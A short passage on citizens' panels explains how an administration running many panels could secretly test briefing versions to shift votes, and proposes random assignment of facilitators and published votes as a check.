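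An administration that ran thousands of panels and controlled their briefings could also experiment on the members. It could give one version of a briefing to 50 panels and another version to 50 more. With 25,000 people in each group, it could detect a difference of about one percentage point in their votes. In an evenly divided case, a shift of one point in its favour would raise its chance of winning a majority on a panel of 501 from 50 percent to about 67. The organisers of a single assembly cannot make this comparison, so the risk would not show up in the record of one-off panels.

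Independent staff could help protect the panels by assigning facilitators and briefings at random and publishing the votes. Anyone could then check whether one facilitator's panels sided with the administration unusually often.
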